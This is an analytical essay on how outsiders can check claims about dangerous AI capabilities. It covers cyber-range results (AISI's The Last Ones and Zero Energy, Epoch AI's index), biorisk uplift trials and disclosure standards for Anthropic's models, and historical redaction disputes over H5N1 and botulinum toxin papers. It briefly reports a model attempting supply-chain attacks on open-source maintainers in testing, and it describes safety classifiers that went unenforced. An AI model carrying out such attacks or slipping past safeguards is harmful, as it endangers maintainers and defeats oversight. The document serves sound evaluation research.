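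The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of hacking exercise. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level challenges. A year earlier, no model could complete any of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment. Neither range had active defenders, so AISI said it could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

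The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did about as well. Because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public, sceptics took this as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated. But AISI's first Mythos results came from an early checkpoint, a version saved before training was complete, and the Glasswing partners had a stronger version. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer checkpoint tested by AISI finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

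Ten attempts are too few to show reliably that the newer checkpoint is better. If the two were equally good, the newer one would still beat the older by at least this margin on The Last Ones nearly one time in five. But Epoch AI found the same gap between the versions on other tests, and concluded that people who thought the two companies' models were equal "were just talking about an earlier version". Both sides were citing real results for "Mythos Preview", and outsiders could not run either version to find out why the two sides disagreed.

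### Epoch AI's index

In June, Epoch AI tried to settle the argument by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index and fitting a straight line to models' scores over time since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend, meaning that at the earlier pace, a model that good would have arrived seven months later. The 90% interval runs from three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

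Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working exploit, so the seven-month figure applies mainly to that skill. Epoch AI says Mythos Preview is much better at this than GPT-5.5. The size of that lead is uncertain because the intervals overlap, but other evidence also suggests that Mythos Preview is ahead. Some earlier comparisons used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, so even a large difference in skill would barely show in the scores.

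The index is also less independent of the companies than one might expect from the number of benchmarks. Several scores come from OpenAI's system cards. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sets of tests, one of which Anthropic built. Another is ExploitBench, which tests models on flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Epoch AI could download the full record of every run for the other models, but for the April version of Mythos Preview it had only the summary scores on ExploitBench's website. Epoch AI published its sources and adjustments, so critics can at least recalculate the index without any score they dispute.

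Epoch AI reached no firm conclusion about Mythos Preview's ability to discover flaws. The best models had nearly reached the top score on every public benchmark it knew of for this skill, and the jump in reported vulnerabilities coincided with a jump in spending. Anthropic was subsidising its partners' searches, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI's best guess was that Mythos Preview's advantage lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The guess about severity fits poorly with later data, since maintainers have rated Claude's findings much less severe than Claude did, although earlier models may have exaggerated even more.

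By September the comparison was out of date. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, had a perfect score on ExploitBench.

### Zero Energy and a test that nobody else can run

As its ranges became too easy for models, AISI built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The models received a goal and no further guidance.

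GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), though the headline of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) suggests a shorter time. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above about 78%, at 95% confidence, but only for this network and setup.

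The setup differed from a real attack in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to alarms, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI also disclosed that it had made a configuration error, which let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting point, when AISI had meant them to break into the outer machines first.

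That error weakens the claim that the models can get into such a network from outside. It weakens the comparison between models less, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. The main finding still holds, since the models had to defeat hardened systems once they reached them. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and AISI's result is evidence from outside the company that the rating is right.

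AISI's work counts as a replication of the companies' claims, and it rules out some explanations that a company's own test cannot, such as a developer choosing easy targets or reporting only its best runs. But no other team can run the test to check AISI's result, so a mistake in the range lasts until AISI notices it. The configuration error went unnoticed at first even though the National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the design, and readers who saw only the scores would have had no reason to suspect it. AISI did report the error, which made its result less impressive, and that gives outsiders some reason to trust the rest of its findings.

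AISI isn't wholly independent of the companies either, since it needs their cooperation to test a model without safeguards. So far it has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models. It makes more public than a classified test like the US government's does. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its technical report, lets critics examine the design and the stated limits, though they can't repeat the runs.

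Agreement between separate private tests can partly make up for this. Irregular, a company whose scores also appear in several AI developers' reports, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its own unpublished exercises. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on simulated attacks rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. In a second set, which uses real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the tasks in the most difficult tier. Two teams using different tests are unlikely to have made the same mistake, so the improvement is probably real. The individual figures are harder to interpret, because Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. The labels may reflect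 what people find difficult, or some of the tasks may be faulty, but outsiders would need to see the tasks to find out.

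## Biological weapons help: company tests behind closed doors and trials in the open

Testers can let a model attack a simulated network, but they cannot safely follow its instructions for making a pathogen. Most evidence on whether AI models help people make biological weapons therefore comes from exam questions, written plans and laboratory work with harmless organisms.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

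In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. These protections include AI classifiers that monitor conversations and block answers that would help with biological weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. According to Anthropic's announcement, the policy also requires ASL-3 when the company has not established that a model is far enough below that threshold.

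*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the decision as a precaution. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, only that it could not rule this out, and it said it might drop the protections if further testing cleared the model. This was neither a presence claim nor an absence claim, but a failed attempt to establish an absence claim. Failing to rule out a capability takes much less evidence than showing that a model helps people build weapons. The decision is also weak evidence about the test results, because after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had resolved to give its next top model the stricter protections whether or not it had shown they were necessary.

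At the same time, Anthropic made two claims that dangerous capabilities were actually absent. It said that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, was below the ASL-3 threshold, and that Opus 4 was far below ASL-4, the level at which a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. These claims drew less attention but depended more on the hidden evidence.

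Other companies expected to face the same decision. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" risk level in its safety policy, because they might help novices create biological weapons.

Outsiders could not see how fully Anthropic applied its protections, either. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months the classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people could use the models there without the classifiers. The disclosure does not show that any of them misused this access, but the public description of the safeguards was incomplete during that time.

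### The tests behind the decision

Anthropic published most of its biological test results in the system card for the two Claude 4 models. These are the tests it used for the ASL-3 threshold that had a numerical or pass-or-fail criterion:

| Test | Anthropic's criterion for concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: people draft a plan to acquire a weapon, with or without Claude | Up to 2.8 times the control score acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
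| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test: laboratory troubleshooting with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above it |
| LAB-Bench: four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Three of four |
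| Designing DNA orders that would work and also evade suppliers' screening | Success for one pathogen | None |

The results were mixed. Opus 4 passed the 80% mark on one virology task, although that score counts the best of five attempts. It beat the experts on one fewer weapons question than Sonnet 3.7 had, though Anthropic considered scores on this test unreliable because people graded the answers. It also beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had judged safe to release without the stricter protections. Biosecurity staff from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model for three days. They reported substantially more risk in some parts of the route to a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

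Anthropic did not publish a rule for combining these results, so a reader could use the table to defend either conclusion about Opus 4. The claim that Sonnet 4 lacks the dangerous capability is harder to follow. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's criteria call for further evaluation. It raised people's scores in the planning trial by a factor of only 1.70, but the trial used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic thought was probably less capable. Anthropic said it planned more testing and did not expect its conclusion to change.

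Some of the evidence against the ASL-4 threshold was thin too. One test consisted of a single expert questioning the models over two days.

### What ten people per group can show

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that Anthropic has not published. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

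Anthropic gives no definition of the ± beside these figures. Suppose it is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, and that each group had ten people. A rough 95% interval for the ratio then comes from five steps:

1. Divide 13 by the square root of 10. This gives the standard error of each average, about 4.1 points.
2. Express it as a share of each average: 4.1/25 = 0.164 for the control group and 4.1/63 = 0.065 for the Claude group.
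3. Combine the two shares: √(0.164² + 0.065²) = 0.177. This is approximately the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio.
4. Multiply by 2.1, the right multiplier for groups this small, to get 0.37. Since e^0.37 is about 1.45, the true ratio could plausibly be 1.45 times larger or smaller than the measured one.
5. Divide and multiply 2.53 by 1.45. The interval runs from 1.7 to 3.7.

If ± 13 is a 95% margin of error instead, the interval is 1.4 to 4.4. If it is a standard error, the interval is roughly 0.8 to 8, and the trial doesn't establish that Claude helped. Stating what the ± 13 means would not help anyone make a weapon.

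On any of these readings, the interval includes 2.8, the upper limit of what Anthropic considered acceptable. If one of ten people in the control group had scored 25 points lower, the measured ratio would have reached 2.8. Anthropic would have needed nearly 120 people in each group to reliably place a ratio of 2.53 below that limit. The trial is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic could not rule out serious uplift, but it would have been poor evidence for ruling it out.

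The interval also accounts only for chance differences between participants. It would not correct for bias if graders could tell which plans Claude had helped write, and Anthropic's description doesn't mention blind grading or random assignment.

### From scores to conclusions

In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological testing of eight AI companies. They found that Anthropic disclosed the most, with ten evaluations for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any such testing. They wrote that they could do little more than take even the most open companies' results on trust.

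One of their examples is the planning trial's upper threshold of five times the control score. The control score was 25%, so the threshold was 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic did not say whether it does. The alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would require a score of 105% if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. If it does mean that and the scale stops at 100%, no model could have reached the level that Anthropic said would create significant additional risk.

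Ho and Berg criticized the published question-and-answer benchmarks for a different reason: models had reached or were approaching the top score on most of them. Although a low score is reassuring, a high score is hard to interpret, because someone who can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to do it. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic's decision largely justified because the tests could not rule out that possibility.

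The *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, similarly asked Anthropic to explain in each system card why a particular test bears on a particular danger and what the test's limitations are. But the institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven companies with a human uplift trial, though Meta had run one for an older model, Llama 3.

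Anthropic withholds information mainly because of the risk of misuse. It did not describe the attack scenarios it considers most important because that might encourage people to attempt them. It also withheld some thresholds and results as sensitive, but shared its complete assessment with its outside testers. For nuclear weapons, even Anthropic doesn't have the full results, because the US government agency that runs the tests gives it only summary figures and guidance.

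Outside evaluators keep secrets for another reason, which is to stop developers from tuning their models to particular questions. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that created the Virology Capabilities Test, does not give companies the answers to its private tests and reports only overall scores. It also keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody. If a model does much worse on that set than on the others, the other questions have probably leaked.

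These reasons apply to the rubric, the attack scenarios and the questions. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is warranted, but point out that companies also withhold harmless information, such as the range of possible scores, how hard testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and who the testers were. They also say that a company has an incentive to test or report too little, because a finding of danger brings burdensome restrictions. Anthropic acted against that incentive in its decision on Opus 4, but not in its claim that Sonnet 4 lacked the dangerous capability.

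### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, researchers from several organisations proposed a standard for what a company should disclose about these tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has six parts:

| Part | What the company should disclose |
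|---|---|
| Relevance | The threat, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, and an example question with a response |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how the testers wrote the marking criteria, who or what did the marking, and how well markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompting and tools |
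| Performance | Average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were, how they performed and under what conditions |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and how the results support it, what would have disproved it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

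The interpretation part is most relevant to the Opus 4 decision. Anthropic gave a criterion for nearly every test, but didn't say what combination of results would have changed its overall conclusion. A company that states that combination before testing also has less room to fit its conclusion to its release plans.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company leave sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that party. For instance, the company could publish a harmless test question and have the third party confirm that it resembles the hidden ones. Anthropic already shares its full assessment with outside testers, so publishing a statement would take little extra work. Readers would still have to trust the third party, but it has less to gain from a favourable answer than the company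 does.

A company can follow the STREAM standard perfectly and still run a bad test, because STREAM assesses how an evaluation is reported, not the evaluation itself. McCaslin and colleagues also note that even a very detailed report may not allow replication if the model or the questions are private. Their guidance on uplift trials is only preliminary.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed and two co-authors (2025) applied the standard, which Reed had helped write, to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that each company disclosed some useful details that the others left out. This suggests that much of the missing information is safe to publish, since at least one competitor had already published the same kind. All three reports were weak on example test material and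 detailed elicitation conditions. Example questions might be hazardous to publish, and elicitation conditions sometimes are too, but a company could usually say how many attempts it allowed and whether the model could search the web.

### Trials with a published design

Researchers have also run uplift trials whose methods outsiders can examine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) summarises two from the GPT-4 period. OpenAI tested 100 people on tasks related to creating a biological threat and found at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND had teams plan attacks with or without an AI model and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Both trials used models far weaker than today's, and neither included laboratory work.

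Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people in 2024. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign of uplift, though everyone, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on the basic procedures. The company then helped sponsor a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Those models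 included Claude Opus 4, so the trial is the closest thing to an outside test of the question Anthropic could not answer in May 2025.

The participants worked alone, for up to 39 sessions of four hours. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

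Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI models either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved far harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

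The results showed signs of a modest benefit. Of the participants with AI models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. The team pooled the tasks and estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

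Some of the models' weaknesses would not have shown up in a written test. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the people who had AI models had a lower opinion of them by the end. But 40% of that group never uploaded a photograph to the models, so more practised users might have done better.

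Outsiders know about these problems because Hong and colleagues published the design. They registered their main outcome before the trial began and their statistical plan before learning who was in which group. They also disclosed changes, including one to the criterion for successfully producing a virus, which they made after the trial ended but before learning the group assignments. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had one seat on its advisory board. This would be more concerning if the funders could have changed the main outcome without anyone noticing.

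Chan and colleagues tested novices on computer-based biology problems and found a much larger effect. They report that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks. The methods were looser than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) explains that for most of the tests, participants picked their tasks from a shared spreadsheet that set their starting condition, and only the longer problems used random assignment. Participants' choice of tasks could have biased the result in either direction. The researchers also could not rule out that people in the control group used AI models elsewhere, but such cheating would make the measured benefit too small, so it can't explain the result.

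The two findings are compatible. A correct answer from a model nearly solves a computer-based problem, but in a laboratory the user still has to carry out the procedure. Anthropic's planning trial was closer to the computer-based tests, so its figure of 2.53 is little help in predicting success in a laboratory.

### Harmless stand-ins

The Active Site trial used an adeno-associated virus, a common tool in gene therapy that is not known to cause disease. It stood in for a dangerous virus that no ethics board would let novices make. Companies also use stand-ins. For example, some of Anthropic's questions are about engineering harmless organisms, to test creative biological reasoning without producing an information hazard.

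A harmless stand-in task can measure skills that dangerous work also requires, such as keeping cells alive and free of contamination. Researchers can publish the whole task, and another laboratory can repeat it. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells. This result is consistent with Anthropic's pilot and is evidence against a common argument that novices cannot do this kind of work without a mentor.

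The differences between the trial and a real attack matter as much. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build without attracting attention, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through to the end. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined attacker might have longer and try harder. Ho and Berg made both points before the trial results were available. Because of these differences, the effect on a real attacker could be larger or smaller than the trial suggests.

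Testing a model on a stand-in also doesn't show how much it knows about the dangerous version. A developer might have removed material on pathogens from the training data, leaving a model that is good at ordinary biology and poor at the hidden tasks. Chan and colleagues describe a later analysis with the opposite concern, that the trial understates the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people assume. According to that analysis, current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

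A company could show how well public stand-in tests predict results on its hidden tests by running several models on both and publishing the scores but not the hidden questions. If the models ranked the same way on both, outsiders could use the public tests as a rough check on the hidden ones.

Outsiders can partly check the results in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Meta compared its programming model, CWM, with three other freely downloadable models on public tests, private tests and private tasks that stand in for dangerous work. CWM did no better than the others overall, and Meta concluded that releasing it would not add to the existing risk. Anyone can download CWM and rerun the public tests. But Meta's conclusion only compares CWM with other models, so it would hold even if all four were dangerous. Meta also did not test what CWM could do after being retrained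 for harmful purposes, which anyone who downloads the model can attempt.

### Company claims in 2026

Anthropic's claims have since become stronger. In June 2026, Anthropic said it was treating Claude Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 has these capabilities, meaning that the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make such a weapon. Anthropic was now claiming the presence of roughly the capability that it could not rule out for Opus 4 sixteen months earlier. The Active Site trial can't confirm or refute this claim, because the models it tested were more than a year older. Anthropic has also run further trials of its own. The table of contents of its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview lists one on virology protocols and another on a catastrophic biological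 scenario.

Anthropic's absence claim is now about a higher level, "CB-2", the ability to replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of *new* weapons. Anthropic says that neither model reaches this level, but for Mythos 5 it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. WDBO also reported in September that Anthropic still held that Opus 4 had been well below the point of meaningfully helping sophisticated users with dangerous research, but said the evidence was no longer certain for today's models.

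The novice trials cannot test the claim about CB-2, because people with no training are a poor substitute for experts in weapons-related biology. A suitable trial would have to compare experts with and without the model, or test whether a capable team with the model can do what normally requires a rare specialist. If it needed close to the 120 people per group that would have settled Anthropic's planning trial, there might not be enough suitable experts willing to take part.

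## Bird flu and botulinum toxin: two biology papers with the key data in dispute

Biologists argued about whether to withhold dangerous results more than a decade before AI companies faced the question. In 2011, after two teams made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, a US advisory board asked them to leave their methods out of their papers. In 2013 a Californian laboratory said it had found a botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could stop, and a journal let it withhold the toxin's gene sequence. The bird flu papers were eventually published in full, and their main result held up. The toxin claim turned out to be largely wrong, but it stood for more than a year, mainly because other laboratories couldn't get the bacteria.

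### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a type of influenza that devastates bird populations but rarely infects people. By early 2012 about 60% of the people with confirmed infections had died. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists didn't know whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led separate studies of the question, with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Both teams produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, in which influenza behaves somewhat as it does in people. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

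Much of the early alarm came from Fouchier's own remarks. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he told an influenza conference that a "stupid" experiment had created an airborne strain and called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. The board advises the government on research that someone could misuse. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that it had no legal authority over publication. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* of 20 December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the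 experiments. The government passed this on as a non-binding request and said it was working on a way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

The board's members, who had been unanimous, explained their reasons in *Science* on 31 January 2012, in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They feared that the methods could help someone cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They thought the useful warning, that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, would reach the world even without the methods. They acknowledged that scientists normally describe their work so that others can replicate it, and called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

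### Why the details could not go only to those who needed them

The board's plan required someone to decide who could see the full papers and keep them secret from everyone else. On 16 and 17 February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss this, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and the redacted versions under tight security and agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers.

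Their main reason was that people monitoring viruses in many countries needed the details, and no organisation had a system for choosing the recipients, sending them the material and keeping it confidential. Building one would have meant settling questions of national and international law, and the group thought the health need was too urgent to wait. Some participants also doubted that redaction would stop a capable attacker. Both teams had used widely known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing.

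The board met again on 29 and 30 March, with revised manuscripts, clarifications from Fouchier and Kawaoka, unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

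The majority thought neither paper would enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both likely to cause severe disease and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's mutations did appear to produce such a virus. The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the data to help officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and choose vaccine strains. They also feared that withholding the data would damage cooperation with the countries where the virus was circulating. The dissenters replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, and that existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

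All 18 voting members had the complete manuscript, and they still disagreed about what Fouchier's virus could do. In January the board's members had written that one team's virus remained highly pathogenic, but by the end of March most of them no longer believed that it was both highly pathogenic and airborne. If the majority was right in March, anyone who relied on the board's January article overestimated the danger. The disagreement was partly due to the design of the experiments. The Geneva group noted that both studies were meant to show that airborne spread was possible, not to measure how severe the disease was or how easily the viruses spread.

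The board published its vote and the reasons on both sides. This gave outsiders a fair idea of how uncertain the experts were, without revealing instructions that could be misused.

People involved gave different explanations for the reversal. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the revised papers were useful for surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse. Kawaoka thought the board now better understood the work's value for public health, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work", because no agency was willing to distribute the details.

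All of these may be true, but Berns's explanation is the most troubling. If the board had still believed the papers were as dangerous as it thought in December, it would have had to choose between showing the details to everyone and showing them to almost nobody. The board itself expected harder cases soon, and urged the government to create a system of controlled access quickly. The Congressional Research Service (2012) included federal licensing of the researchers allowed to see such results among the options for Congress. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, said that the board had "kicked the can down the road", as reported in CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. (CIDRAP is the University of Minnesota research centre that Osterholm directs.)

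The US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. No review had overturned the central finding. Two teams had reached it with different methods and different sets of mutations, so a mistake in one laboratory was an unlikely explanation. Readers of redacted papers would also have known this, but they could not have judged how dangerous the viruses were, the question that had divided the board.

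### A toxin that no antitoxin could stop

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, causes the paralysing disease botulism and is one of the most poisonous substances known. Scientists sort it into types by which antitoxin neutralises it. By 2013 they knew of seven types, A to G, and the US government stockpiled antitoxin against all of them. Any claim to have found a new type is alarming, because a toxin normally counts as new only if the existing antitoxins fail against it.

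In October 2013, Barash and Arnon reported a new type of botulinum toxin in *A Novel Strain of Clostridium botulinum*. The two worked at the California Department of Public Health and had isolated the bacteria from a baby with botulism. The strain produced two toxins, type B and one they could not identify. Antitoxins from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), used singly and in combination, did not neutralise the second toxin in mice, and neither did a seven-type antitoxin from the US Army. A new antitoxin they raised against the strain did protect mice. They named the second toxin type H, the first new type in more than 40 years.

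The alarm therefore rested on failed attempts to neutralise the toxin. These failures may have more to do with the method than with the toxin, as can happen when a model fails a test. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxins at the University of Wisconsin–Madison for 30 years, raised several such doubts in a letter to the journal, *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (Johnson, 2014). He argued that when a strain makes a lot of type B and little of another toxin, it is very hard to tell which one killed a mouse. It was also unclear whether Barash and Arnon had confirmed that their antitoxins worked properly. Johnson suspected that the toxin was a hybrid of types A and F, partly because of results in Barash and Arnon's paper. The published methods were enough for him to raise these objections, but settling them required the bacteria or the gene sequence.

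The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally required authors to deposit gene sequences in a public database. It waived the rule at Arnon's request, because the sequence might help someone make the toxin. In *Redaction of sensitive data*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no earlier life-science paper with redactions for security reasons. All six had signed the NSABB article on bird flu.

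David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, told the health reporter Helen Branswell that the finding was important enough to share with other scientists promptly. The journal planned to add the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin. Fouchier, whose own paper had waited months, asked why the Californians had not held their paper until an antitoxin existed. One of the journal's referees had already advised waiting a year or two and then publishing everything, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). The referee agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but wrote that the paper had little value for medicine or biodefence without it.

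The journal's plan was to keep the sequence secret until there was an antitoxin, but this was flawed because other laboratories needed the bacteria or the sequence to find out whether an existing antitoxin worked. An antitoxin in the government's stockpile turned out to work.

### Who could check the claim, and when

NPR pieced together much of the history from emails that it obtained under California's public records law. Later reports complete it:

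| Date | Event | Who outside California could test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The CDC first asks for the strain | Nobody |
| 29 May 2012 | Arnon meets officials from several federal agencies, who ask for the strain | Nobody |
| October 2013 | The papers appear without the sequence | Nobody |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the strain | The CDC, later joined by other vetted laboratories |
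| December 2014 | Government scientists publish the sequence, and NPR reports that existing antitoxin works | Vetted laboratories can test the strain, and anyone can analyse the sequence |
| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their tests | The same, now with a published study to criticise |

The officials at the 2012 meeting wanted to know whether the stockpiled treatments would work. That September Michael Kurilla, who directed biodefence research at NIH, wrote to Arnon that without a live strain he would "simply declare defeat". After publication, Johnson asked for the strain or the sequence but got neither. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for the sequence several times, and told NPR that Arnon replied by telling him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel thought the sequence alone would not be enough to make a weapon, and said that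 even part of it would have helped hospitals recognise patients poisoned by the toxin.

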